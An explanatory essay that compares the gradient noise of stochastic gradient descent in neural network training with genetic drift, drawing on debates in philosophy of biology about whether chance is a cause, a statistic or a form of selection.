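# Is the noise in neural network training a cause, a form of selection, or a feature of the model?

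## What is the noise in training, and what could it mean to say that it causes something?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function do something useful, such as name what is in a picture or predict the next word of a text. Most training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters in many small steps, each based on a small random sample of the data. Each step therefore differs a little from the one that the whole data set would give, and researchers call this difference gradient noise.

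Researchers have long disputed whether this noise does anything of interest. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, cite work going back to 1993 suggesting that small samples produce networks that cope better with new data, and several papers from 2017 onwards that dispute this. Others have compared the process to evolution. Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, describe SGD and Darwinian evolution with the same type of equation, in which one part pushes in a definite direction and the other adds random spread. This leaves the question of whether the noise is a cause of what networks become, works like selection, or is only a feature of how people describe training.

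### One step of SGD

The loss measures how badly the network does on an example, and the training loss $L$ is its average over all $N$ training examples. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. SGD moves the parameters against the gradient, by a distance proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, which the engineer sets. Each update uses a minibatch of $B$ examples.

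Training runs can repeat this step millions of times. The 8-billion-parameter dense model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) went through 3 million updates on minibatches of 512 text sequences, then 500,000 more on minibatches of 2,048.

Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters after $t$ steps, $g_B$ for the gradient on the minibatch and $\nabla L$ for the average gradient over all the training data. Then

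$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_B(\theta_t) = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t) - \eta\, \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t = g_B(\theta_t) - \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The second form only adds and subtracts the average gradient, which splits the step into a directed part (the mean term) and the gradient noise $\xi_t$. Mathematicians usually call the directed part the drift, as does *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026). This drift is easy to confuse with genetic drift, which is chance change in the make-up of a population and so is more like the gradient noise.

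Every training example is equally likely to enter the minibatch, so $\xi_t$ averages to zero over all possible minibatches. Its covariance describes how much it varies along each parameter and how those variations are related. When the examples are drawn independently, this covariance is $C(\theta)/B$, where $C(\theta)$ is the covariance of single-example gradients. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives this by writing each example's gradient as the average gradient plus a deviation. Averaging $B$ independent deviations divides their covariance by $B$.

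In a network with one parameter and four training examples, the gradients at the current parameter value might be 3, 1, −1 and 1, with a mean of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update from all four examples lowers the parameter by 0.1. An update from a single example lowers it by 0.3, lowers it by 0.1 (for two of the four examples) or raises it by 0.1, so one draw in four moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the full update. The gradients' deviations from the mean are 2, 0, −2 and 0. Their squares average to 2, which is the noise variance for a batch of one. For a batch of two drawn with replacement, the variance is half that, or 1.

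If the two examples must be different, there are six possible pairs and the variance drops further, to 2/3. *Improved generalization by noise enhancement* (Mori and Ueda, 2020) gives an exact formula for this case. It contains the factor $(N-B)/(N-1)$, which is 2/3 here and reaches zero when the minibatch includes every example. Full-batch training uses all the data in every update, so it has no minibatch noise.

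The noise also depends on where the parameters are. If all four gradients had been 1, every minibatch would have given the same step, and there would have been no noise at any batch size. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) concludes more generally that the noise disappears at parameter values where the training loss is zero. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) separates two things that the word "noise" covers. One is the draw of examples, which does not depend on the parameters. The other is the resulting disturbance of the gradient, which depends on them because it is the draw multiplied by the examples' gradients at that point.

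### How strong is the noise?

The usual rough measure of the noise is the noise scale, $\eta/B$. The formula above shows why the batch size belongs in it. The reason for including the learning rate is less obvious, because it multiplies both the mean term and the noise.

If we train on the same four examples with batches of one, and the gradients stay the same as the parameter moves, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the parameter by 0.1 on average, with a variance of $0.1^2 \times 2 = 0.02$. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.001 also lower it by 0.1 on average, but the variance is only $100 \times 0.001^2 \times 2 = 0.0002$, a hundred times less, because many small errors largely cancel. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) prove the general result in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At a fixed batch size, as the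 learning rate shrinks, the path of SGD over a fixed stretch of training approaches a smooth path with no randomness, and the random deviations from that path are of order $\sqrt{\eta/B}$. They call $\eta/B$ the "effective temperature". Changing the batch size changes the amount of noise but not its shape, meaning which directions are noisier than others.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of the ratio in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*. They trained an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, then again with both numbers five times larger, and the learning curves nearly coincided. In another experiment, on two networks, scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size reproduced the small-batch curve better than scaling it with the square root of the batch size.

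That rule does not carry over to every kind of training. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), who build large language models, report in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that the square-root rule needed only a small correction in their tuning runs. The ratio $\eta/B$ is a good guide to plain SGD at modest learning rates, but a less accurate one elsewhere.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define a different quantity with a similar name, the "gradient noise scale". In its simple form, it is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In the example above it is $2/1^2 = 2$, so noise and signal are equally strong at a batch size of two. It is used to predict the largest useful batch size, and its formula does not include the learning rate. *Critical Batch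 Size Revisited* (2025) argues that even this use rests on strong assumptions.

### Flat minima, sharp minima and generalisation

Much of the argument about noise concerns where training ends up. A minimum, or low point of the loss, is flat if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it and sharp if the loss rises steeply. Curvature measures this steepness. If the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, the curvature is $h$, and moving $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 when $h = 1$ and by 0.5 when $h = 100$. With many parameters, the curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian. Jastrzębski and colleagues define the width of a minimum by the Hessian's trace, the sum of the curvatures along the separate parameters, so that a lower trace means a wider minimum.

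A known weakness of this definition is that flatness depends partly on how the network is written down. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10,\ b = 0.1$ compute the same function and both have zero loss, but the trace, $a^2 + b^2$, is 2 at the first and just over 100 at the second. Jastrzębski and colleagues grant that some sharp minima predict as well as wide ones, but reply that SGD does not move toward them in practice. This claim is empirical, and weaker than the claim that flatness makes a network good.

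For most purposes, a good network is one that generalises, meaning that it performs well on data it was not trained on. Flat minima and good generalisation often occur together in experiments, but they are separate properties, so evidence that noise leads to flat minima is not yet evidence that it improves generalisation. Sclocchi and colleagues found that noise improved generalisation in some training regimes and harmed it in others.

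### Where else chance enters a run

The choice of minibatches is one source of chance among several. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the main ones:

- the initial parameters, which training software draws at random before the first step;
- the order of the data, which decides which examples share a minibatch and when each minibatch comes up;
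- augmentation, the random alteration of training examples, for instance by flipping an image left to right;
- dropout and similar methods, which randomly switch off parts of the network while it trains;
- low-level operations on graphics processors, which can give slightly different results from the same inputs.

Gradient noise here means the noise that comes from the order of the data. Practitioners usually shuffle the data and work through it, which amounts to drawing examples without replacement. Adhikari and colleagues show that this produces very different noise from drawing with replacement. Full-batch training removes this minibatch noise, but a run can still be random because augmentation and dropout also disturb the gradient.

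Most of the randomness in training comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose draws are all fixed in advance by a starting number called the seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that with the seeds for initial parameters, data order and augmentation all fixed, repeated runs produced the same network every time. The exception is variation from the hardware, which Summers and Dinneen could switch off, with a loss of about 15 per cent in speed, but could not seed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that with every other source of randomness removed, runs still differed on specialised processors but not on an ordinary one.

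So the draws are "random" only in the sense that they don't depend on what the examples contain or on what would help the network learn. Seeds make it possible to test causes with very clean interventions, which change one factor and hold the others fixed to see whether the outcome changes. An experimenter can replay a run exactly, or replay it with only the data order changed, which few sciences can do with chance events.

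### Three claims about the noise, and a doubt

"The noise causes something" can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that noise makes runs differ. It can be tested by changing only the seed for the data order. Summers and Dinneen did this 100 times with a small image classifier, and on average two of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test images, so the claim is true of at least that network. But minibatch noise is not special in this respect, because the training process is so sensitive that almost any disturbance makes a difference. Summers and Dinneen also changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, and the networks varied about as much.

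A stronger claim is that noise shifts outcomes in a predictable direction, for instance towards flatter minima. Changing the seed cannot test this, since one seed gives as much noise as another. The experimenter has to change the strength or form of the noise and compare groups of runs. Jastrzębski and colleagues varied learning rate and batch size over a grid and found lower curvature at the end of training where $\eta/B$ was higher. But a smaller batch also means more updates per pass through the data, and a higher learning rate means longer steps, so either change alters more than the noise. Mori and Ueda avoided this problem by combining two independent minibatches with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, which leaves the average step unchanged and multiplies the noise variance by $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$. With $\alpha = 2$, the variance is five times larger at the same learning rate and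 batch size. The claim also needs a mechanism, because the noise averages to zero at every step, although this does not rule out a systematic effect over many steps.

The boldest claim is that noise acts as a selection process. Mori and Ueda use the language of selection when they discuss why strong noise might favour some solutions, writing that "only minima around which the SGD noise is weak enough survive". Selection ordinarily needs several candidates, differences between them, and a process in which those differences affect which candidates last. But a single SGD run contains only one network, whose parameters change during training, so anyone who describes the run as selection has to say what the candidates are. Showing that noise predictably shifts the outcome does not identify them. Population-based training (PBT), by contrast, trains many networks in parallel and repeatedly replaces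 the worse ones with altered copies of the better ones, so both the candidates and the rule for choosing among them are explicit.

All of these views face the objection that "noise" is only a name for the departure from an average that somebody chose. In an ordinary run, the computer calculates the minibatch gradient and takes the step. It never calculates the average gradient, and we split the update into a mean term and noise only when we analyze it. There is also more than one average to choose from. McCandlish and colleagues describe the true gradient as the one for the entire data set "or, more abstractly", for the distribution that the data came from, and these give different amounts of noise. If an update uses all four examples from above, its noise relative to their average is zero. If we instead treat the four as independent draws from an endless supply whose gradients also have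 variance 2, the same kind of update has noise of variance 0.5 by the $1/B$ rule. The computer does the same arithmetic in both cases and lowers the parameter by the same 0.1. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman describe this dependence in general form, with one covariance for a fixed data set and another for fresh data.

The objection is a good one, but it mainly casts doubt on the idea that noise is a separate ingredient, added to the true gradient and having effects of its own. Talk of noise as a selecting force depends most on this idea. We can still say that different minibatches lead to different networks, since that is a fact about training runs and can be stated without mentioning noise. A finding that small batches end in flatter places than large ones is also less affected, because it compares two procedures and doesn't require a true gradient.

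## When does chance count as a cause in evolution?

Since 2002, philosophers of biology have disputed whether genetic drift (chance change in a population's make-up) is a cause of evolution or only the difference between how a population changed and how theorists expected it to change. The idea of drift is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* recounts that in 1873 the naturalist John Gulick described snails that looked very different from one another although they lived in very similar surroundings. Natural selection seemed a poor explanation, because it should produce different forms where conditions differ. Gulick suggested that small groups had moved to new areas, where new variations arose and lasted because nothing eliminated them.

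### Sampling in a small population

The standard model of drift takes its name from two founders of population genetics, Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. It describes $N$ adults that mate at random, each with two copies of a gene. The gene comes in two variants, or alleles, and a fraction $p$ of all the copies are of the allele A. The adults produce an unlimited supply of gametes (eggs and sperm) with the same fraction of A, and we draw $2N$ of these at random to form the next generation. The number of A copies then behaves like the number of heads in $2N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If $p'$ is the new frequency,

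$$E[p'] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p') = \frac{p(1-p)}{2N}.$$

With ten adults, and so 20 gametes, a starting frequency of 0.5 gives the next generation's frequency a variance of 0.0125 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. A move to 0.4 or 0.6 in one generation would therefore be unsurprising. With 2,000 gametes, the standard deviation is about 0.011, and the same move would be close to impossible.

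The variance also depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. If only one of 20 copies is A, the chance that all 20 draws miss it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. After that there are no A gametes left to draw, and the allele stays lost unless mutation or migration brings it back. Variation therefore runs down. Its usual measure is heterozygosity, $2p(1-p)$, the chance that two copies picked at random (with replacement) are different. From the mean and variance above,

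$$E[2p'(1-p')] = 2p(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right),$$

so on average a population loses 5 per cent of its heterozygosity per generation with 20 gametes and 0.05 per cent with 2,000.

None of this mathematics is in dispute. The quarrel is about what in the world it describes.

### Drift as a way of sampling

In 1984, John Beatty proposed that what biologists called drift was mostly indiscriminate sampling. In each generation, only some organisms become parents. If this happens without regard to their physical differences, it is drift, and if those differences matter, it is selection. The same distinction applies to which of a parent's gametes end up in its offspring. The usual illustration is drawing coloured balls from an urn. A blindfolded person samples indiscriminately with respect to colour, while a person looking for red balls does not. A colour-blind predator hunting snails with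 shells of different colours also samples indiscriminately with respect to colour.

Beatty argued that the concepts of selection and drift are hard to distinguish when selection has an improbable result. He imagined light and dark moths in a wood where 40 per cent of the trees are light and 60 per cent are dark, and where birds eat the moths that stand out. Dark moths should do better, but suppose that, by chance, unusually many of them land on light trees and get eaten, so that light moths become more common. This looks like selection because the birds chose their prey by colour, but it also looks like drift because the better-suited type declined.

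If he was right, biologists in one of the big disputes of the twentieth century had spent decades arguing over an unclear question: how much of evolution is drift and how much is selection. In *Are Random Drift and Natural Selection Conceptually Distinct?*, published in a journal the following year, Millstein (2001) set out to defend the distinction, stating it in terms of causes as Jonathan Hodge had in 1987. *7 Things You Should Believe About Drift and Selection* (Millstein 2007) defines the two briefly: in drift, heritable physical differences between entities are causally irrelevant to differences in their reproductive success, and in selection they are causally relevant.

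On this account, drift and selection are processes, and neither has to produce a particular result. The moths underwent selection with an unlucky outcome, and drift can spread the better-adapted type by chance. Both can also occur in one population. The biologist Maxime Lamotte, who studied more than 900 populations of a land snail in the 1950s, thought that camouflage gave some shell colours an advantage and that the chance make-up of the first colonists also mattered a good deal.

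Whether sampling is indiscriminate depends on the trait. Otsuka (2016), in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, imagines lizards whose predators take no account of how thick their skin is. The same predators may well catch slow lizards more often than fast ones, so their attacks are indiscriminate for skin thickness but discriminate for speed. Attacks can differ in this way only if the two traits are causally unconnected. If thick-skinned lizards tended to be faster, thick skin would spread along with speed, an example of what Elliott Sober calls selection of a trait without selection for it.

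### One process with two outcomes

Robert Brandon, in *The Difference Between Selection and Drift* (2005), denies that selection and drift are two processes. He starts with an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls and draws four times, putting the ball back after each draw. If every ball has the same chance of being drawn, the expected result is two of each colour, which happens in 37.5 per cent of trials. He then supposes that the red paint is sticky, which makes the sampling discriminate and gives each draw a 75 per cent chance of yielding red. The expected result is now three red and one black, which happens in about 42 per cent of trials. Most trials miss the expected result in both cases, though slightly fewer do with the sticky paint.

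Brandon concludes that drift and selection are two possible outcomes of one process, sampling. He calls the outcome drift whenever sampling error makes reproduction differ from what was expected. He calls it selection when some organisms leave more offspring than others because their chances were better, and the result matches those chances. We can therefore tell the two apart only after the fact, and only if we know the organisms' fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring we should expect them to have. On this view, if the moths' wood counts as a single environment, both selection and drift occurred there.

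He also argues that Millstein draws her line in the wrong place. Chances can be unequal to any degree, and he doubts that any real population has ever had perfectly equal ones. Making them slightly unequal also changes little. Biologists call an allele "effectively neutral" if its effect on fitness is so small for the population's size that they expect drift to dominate.

Part of this criticism fails because Brandon takes indiscriminate sampling to mean that every individual has the same chance, which is stricter than Millstein's definition. Snails at the edge of a wood may be more likely than others to found a new colony, but if shell colour has nothing to do with which snails live at the edge, the founders are still an indiscriminate sample with respect to colour. Brandon's point about tiny fitness differences is harder to answer. Millstein can reply that alleles with such small differences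 undergo weak selection and drift at the same time, but it may then be very hard to detect the selection in the data.

The outcome-based definition has an odd consequence of its own. If each draw has a 55 per cent chance of yielding red, the expected number of reds in four draws is 2.2. No trial can produce 2.2 reds, so by this definition every trial involves some drift.

### The case that drift is only a statistic

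Two papers from 2002, one by Mohan Matthen and André Ariew and one by Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew, made a more radical claim. Its supporters, now called statisticalists, accept that individual births and deaths have causes but deny that anything further goes on at the level of the population, where drift and selection are supposed to operate. For them, drift is a departure from the outcome that fitness differences predict, whatever its cause.

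Matthen and Ariew imagine two similar populations under the same selective pressures. One trait takes over in the first population and its rival in the second. They argue that the explanation is the same in both cases, just as the same coin explains two heads in one series of ten tosses and four in another. In their view, no additional cause was present in one population and absent from the other. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew add that the events people call drift, such as a lightning strike, are no different in kind from those they call selection.

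Jessica Pfeifer (2005) takes a position between these two views. She suggests that the probabilities in natural selection arise at least partly because we ignore some features of the environment. In her account, the ignored features cause drift and the rest cause selection. The boundary between drift and selection therefore depends on our description, but the causes of both are real.

Statisticalists also appeal to the mathematics. The Price equation, which gives the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next, is in its simplest form

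$$\Delta \bar Z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, W)}{\bar W},$$

where $Z$ is the trait, $W$ is an individual's number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. If offspring inherit the trait perfectly, this is true by algebra, whatever caused the differences in $W$. Matthen and Ariew infer from results like this that the theory of evolving populations is an application of probability theory and says nothing about causes.

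Otsuka replies that to fill in the right-hand side of the equation, we have to know how many offspring each individual had, and by then we already know what the next generation looks like. The equation therefore only describes a change, and predicting one takes causal assumptions. For example, if good soil makes some plants both taller and more fertile, and height differences come only from the soil, then taller plants will have more offspring, but the next generation will be no taller on average.

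That refutes the argument from mathematics, but not the coin argument. It seems right that drift in general cannot explain why one trait won in one population and its rival won in another. But drift might explain how much the populations end up differing.

### The manipulation argument

Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber (2005 and 2007) build their case on this. They rely on James Woodward's theory of causation, on which a cause is something that we could in principle intervene on to change the effect or its probability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

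1. If an intervention on one variable changes the probabilities of another variable's values, the first is a cause of the second.
2. Starting replicate populations with fewer founders makes them differ more from one another later on.
3. Changing the number of founders is a way of changing drift.
4. Therefore drift is a cause of how much populations come to differ.

They support the second premise with a 1957 experiment by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky, who set up twenty populations of fruit flies in which two forms of a chromosome started out equally common. Ten populations had 20 founders each and ten had 4,000. All twenty lived in the same conditions for about a year and a half. By the end, the populations with 20 founders differed more from one another than the populations with 4,000 did.

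Twenty flies carry 40 copies of the chromosome, so the Wright-Fisher formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the chromosome's frequency from the founding alone. For 4,000 flies it is about 0.006, some fourteen times smaller. Selection was also acting on the chromosomes, as the paper's title (*An Experimental Study of Interaction between Genetic Drift and Natural Selection*) indicates. So the number of founders affected the outcome even under selection.

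This avoids the coin argument because Reisman and Forber do not claim that drift explains any one population's result. Tossing a coin ten times instead of a thousand does not explain why it came up heads six times, but it makes getting at least 60 per cent heads much more likely.

Statisticalists can still object to the first premise. An intervention reveals a cause only if the two variables are logically separate. Changing a man's marital status changes whether he is a bachelor, but it doesn't cause him to be one. Otsuka reports that Matthen and Ariew raised this objection to such causalist arguments, mainly with selection in mind. The objection may seem to fit drift even better, since $2N$ appears in the formula for the variance, and a smaller $N$ gives a larger variance by arithmetic alone.

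### Population size and the details of sampling

The third premise is the weakest. Millstein's own entry on drift in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the size of a population is not a process. If you draw four balls blindfolded from an urn instead of 400, the sample is less reliable, but the way you draw them is the same. Perhaps Reisman and Forber have shown only that population size matters in populations that are already drifting.

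Hayley Clatterbuck (2015) offers a way to repair the argument. She notes that philosophers have concentrated on the Wright-Fisher model, although biologists have other models that make different predictions. In the Eldon-Wakeley model, a single parent occasionally produces a large share of the next generation. We could intervene on a population to make such events more common, which would change how the sampling happens, not just the population's size.

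Two random processes can have the same mean and variance but very different chances of a large jump. In a population with 100 copies of a gene, half of them A, the Wright-Fisher model gives the frequency of A a standard deviation of 0.05 over one generation. The chance that it jumps from 0.5 to above 0.8 is less than one in a billion. Suppose instead that in 99 generations out of 100 every copy leaves exactly one descendant, and in the remaining one a single random copy replaces all the others. The average change is still zero, and the variance is still $\tfrac{1}{100}\,p(1-p)$. But the frequency usually does not move, and when it does it goes straight to 0 or 1. The chance of a jump above 0.8 is now one in 200.

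We can't predict what drift will do from the number of copies and the variance alone. We also have to know how the organisms reproduce, which is an empirical question. This weakens the objection that the link between population size and spread is merely logical, because the link follows mathematically only if we assume a particular kind of sampling.

Otsuka reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In a simple model with perfect inheritance, the variance of the change in a population's average trait is

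$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta \bar Z) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)\,\mathrm{Var}(W)}{N \bar W^2}.$$

Part of the variation in offspring number, $\mathrm{Var}(W)$, comes from causes unrelated to the trait, such as an unlucky meeting with a predator. We can increase this part without changing $N$. Suppose that 100 individuals have two offspring each on average, that the trait has a variance of 1 and no effect on reproduction, and that the variance in offspring number is 2. The formula gives 0.005. If chance raises the variance in offspring number to 8 while the average stays at two, the formula gives 0.02. Cutting the population to 25 while keeping the variance in offspring number at 2 would give the same result.

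In this model, we intervene on individuals' traits, luck and number of offspring. That fits an argument by Pierrick Bourrat (2018), who agrees that drift involves causes but thinks Reisman and Forber put them at the wrong level. On Woodward's theory, a causal relationship gives better explanations if it still holds when background conditions change. Bourrat argues that relationships between individual-level variables are more stable in this way than relationships between population-level ones. The examples above give him some support, because the effect of population size depends on how reproduction works. But he thinks it is reasonable to speak of population-level causes when drift depends on truly indeterministic events.

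The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Bourrat does not discuss Clatterbuck's intervention, which might meet his own standard better than population size does. This disagreement is among people who think that chance in evolution has real causes behind it. Bourrat's position may not count for much against a statisticalist who has always accepted causes at the individual level.

### Does drift have a direction?

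Part of the dispute began in 1984, when Sober compared evolutionary factors to forces. Selection pushes a population towards the fitter type. Drift has a strength, which depends on population size, but it can move the population in either direction. Sober called it a force "of a different color". Matthen and Ariew gave the lack of a constant direction as one reason to deny that drift is a force.

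Christopher Stephens replied in 2004 that drift does have a direction, because it removes heterozygosity. Brandon answered two years later that removing heterozygosity is not enough to give drift a direction. If two alleles start out equally common, we can predict that one of them will take over, but not which. He compared this to being told that a force of 20 newtons is acting on an object, but not in which direction.

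Both are right about the Wright-Fisher model, because they describe different quantities. The average change in allele frequency is zero in every generation, and the frequency must eventually reach 0 or 1, so an allele's chance of taking over equals its current frequency. An allele at 0.05, for example, has a 5 per cent chance. Average heterozygosity, however, falls each generation by the factor given earlier. Drift therefore has a direction in the amount of variation but not in the frequency of A.

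It is less clear that it matters whether drift is called a "force". Charles Pence (2017) defends the term by pointing to Brownian motion, the jiggling of small particles in a fluid, where physics already allows forces with random directions. But he also says that nobody in the debate has explained what calling drift a force is meant to achieve. Reisman and Forber argue that drift is a cause and take no position on whether it is a force. That seems wise, since the manipulation argument is about the spread of outcomes and does not require drift to have a direction.

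### When selection keeps changing its mind

Selection, as well as sampling, can produce directionless change. Suppose pale snails survive better in hot summers and dark ones in cool summers. If the weather varies irregularly, the frequency of pale shells will go up and down with no lasting trend, and the record may look just like drift. Biologists call this fluctuating selection, because in every summer shell colour affects which snails survive.

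Wright at one time counted such fluctuations as a form of drift, along with fluctuations in mutation and migration. Arthur Cain and John Currey objected in 1963 that this grouped together processes that differ in biological significance. They proposed the name "sampling drift" for the narrower idea, and Wright later adopted the name. The distinction is harder to draw if drift is defined by its outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an advantage of defining drift as a process.

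The two processes should respond differently to population size. In the Wright-Fisher model, a hundred times as many gametes makes the typical fluctuation ten times smaller, but a hot summer favours pale snails as much in a large population as in a small one. The frequency of pale snails should also tend to rise and fall together in neighbouring populations that share the same weather, whereas random sampling causes independent changes in each population.

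Fisher and E. B. Ford tried the first of these tests in 1947, on the scarlet tiger moth. They concluded that selection was at work because the moth's gene frequencies changed too much from year to year for drift to be responsible, and the changes were no smaller in large populations than in small ones. Wright replied that ruling out drift would not prove selection. He also noted that they had left out population sizes for the years with the significant changes. If the population had shrunk in those years, drift could have produced the changes. Lamotte had better data, of a kind few species allow, from hundreds of snail populations of different sizes. He showed that the small populations varied more among themselves than the large ones, as sampling predicts.

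### Four tests

The participants in this debate have not agreed on a definition of drift, but their arguments provide four tests for any claim that chance is a cause. A claim that passes one test may fail the others.

- **Process.** Do the differences between the candidates play a causal part in which of them are taken? If they do, the process is selection on Millstein's account, even if its direction keeps changing or the better candidates happen to lose. We have to name the trait before we can answer.
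- **Manipulability.** If we change the strength of the sampling and hold everything else fixed, do the probabilities of the outcomes change? This calls for many replicate populations, because what changes may be the spread of the results and not their average. It also matters whether the intervention reaches the sampling itself or only the number of individuals.
- **Direction.** Which quantity, if any, does the process move one way on average? The answer can be different for two quantities in the same population, as it is for allele frequency and heterozygosity.
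- **Details of sampling.** Do two ways of sampling with the same average and the same variance lead to different results? If they do, as in the population of 100 gene copies, then "a departure from expectation" is too thin a description of what chance is doing there.

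## How closely does noisy gradient descent resemble selection with genetic drift?

Before comparing gradient noise with drift, we have to ask whether training a single network can be selection at all. The usual standard comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

1. The individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
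2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A single run of SGD has no population and no offspring, so it fails all three as they stand.

### Selection without a population

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes a broader category that needs neither. He considers any system with features, whose values at a given moment make up the system's state. The system undergoes cumulative selection if:

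1. the values vary randomly over time;
2. some states persist longer than others;
3. the present state persists about as long as recent states did.

The persistence of a state is the time it takes to change by a set amount. The system leaves less persistent states sooner, so it spends most of its time in persistent ones, and an observer will probably find it in one.

Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock, adapted from Richard Dawkins. The lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second to get one particular phrase will need about $10^{25}$ years on average. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase takes about ten minutes, even if the letters must be matched in order. There is only one lock, and nothing reproduces. He argues that selection requires several options but not several individuals, just as a diner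 can select a dish from a single menu.

He counts SGD as an example. The network is the system, its parameters are the features, and each update varies them. The state changes quickly far from an optimum, where the gradients are large, and lasts near one, where they are small. A small learning rate keeps each state similar to the one before. He raises the objection that the gradient steers the variation, so it isn't random in the way his first condition requires. He replies that selective breeders also steer variation, and that admitting biased search "seems to do little harm". He adds that he includes the example mostly to stimulate ideas.

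Letting steered change satisfy the first condition is a problem for our question, because a process could then count as selection without any noise. For example, in full-batch training on the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ with a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves $\theta$ a tenth of the way to zero. That is a move of 0.1 from $\theta = 1$ but only 0.01 from $\theta = 0.1$. States near the optimum therefore last longer, and successive states are similar, but nothing random happens. If steered change were enough, this run would be cumulative selection, and so would a marble sinking to the bottom of a bowl of honey.

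Small gradients also do not imply low loss. A network on a high plateau of the loss may stay there for a long time, and since Arthur defines an adaptation as a value that increases persistence, being stuck would count as one. SGD does not always stop at a minimum either, because the gradients of single examples can be nonzero there even though their average is zero. If four examples have gradients of 2, 0, −2 and 0 at the minimum, then with batches of one and a learning rate of 0.1, half of all updates move the parameter by 0.2.

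This suggests a better case for his classification than the one he gives. Among parameter values with the same low loss, the average gradient gives no direction, so most of the movement comes from the noise. SGD should quickly leave values where the gradients from individual examples differ strongly, and stay longer where they are similar. The variation is undirected, and some values persist longer than others because the noise is weaker there.

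### Where drift fits in

Arthur excludes genetic drift from cumulative selection. Brandon argued in 2014 that drift meets Lewontin's conditions because some variants in a finite population leave more offspring than others. Arthur replies that Lewontin's second condition concerns probabilities of survival and reproduction, which are equal for neutral variants even when some leave more offspring. If he is right and gradient noise is like drift, the noise cannot be what makes SGD a form of selection.

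But the exclusion is not very secure. When Arthur derives Lewontin's conditions from his own, he treats the frequency of a variant as the state of the population and measures how long that frequency takes to move. By this measure, drift makes some states more persistent than others, even when no variant has an advantage. With 20 gametes, the frequency of a neutral allele changes with a standard deviation of 0.11 if it starts at 0.5, about 0.05 if it starts at 0.05, and zero if the allele has already gone. Arthur has to say whether his second condition is about variants or states of the population. A single network has states but no competing variants, so the condition would have to be about its states. A random walk whose steps vary in size from place to place may then qualify as selection.

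### What mutation and gradient descent have in common

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) compared the two processes mathematically in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They studied a very simple evolutionary procedure in which a program adds a small random number, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to each parameter of a network. It keeps the change if the loss $U$ does not rise. If the loss rises by $\Delta U$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$ and otherwise undoes it, so a larger $\beta$ makes the test stricter.

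We can see why this resembles gradient descent in a network with one parameter, where the loss has slope $g > 0$. Mutations of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ are equally likely. The program always keeps $-\epsilon$, which lowers the loss, and keeps $+\epsilon$ with probability of about $1 - \beta g \epsilon$. The average change over the pair is

$$\tfrac12\left[\epsilon(1-\beta g\epsilon) - \epsilon\right] = -\tfrac12 \beta g \epsilon^2,$$

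and averaging over mutations of all sizes gives $-\tfrac12\beta\sigma^2 g$. This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. In general, as the mutations shrink, the parameters $x$ follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla U(x) + \xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The match is exact only in the limit, but Whitelam and colleagues also found it in simulations with mutations of finite size. They point out that it takes no population, only one network and a rule for accepting changes.

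The noise in this process is strong. With a slope of 1, $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical move is about 0.1 in either direction, while the average move is 0.005 downhill, so the gradient's effect only becomes visible over many steps or many runs.

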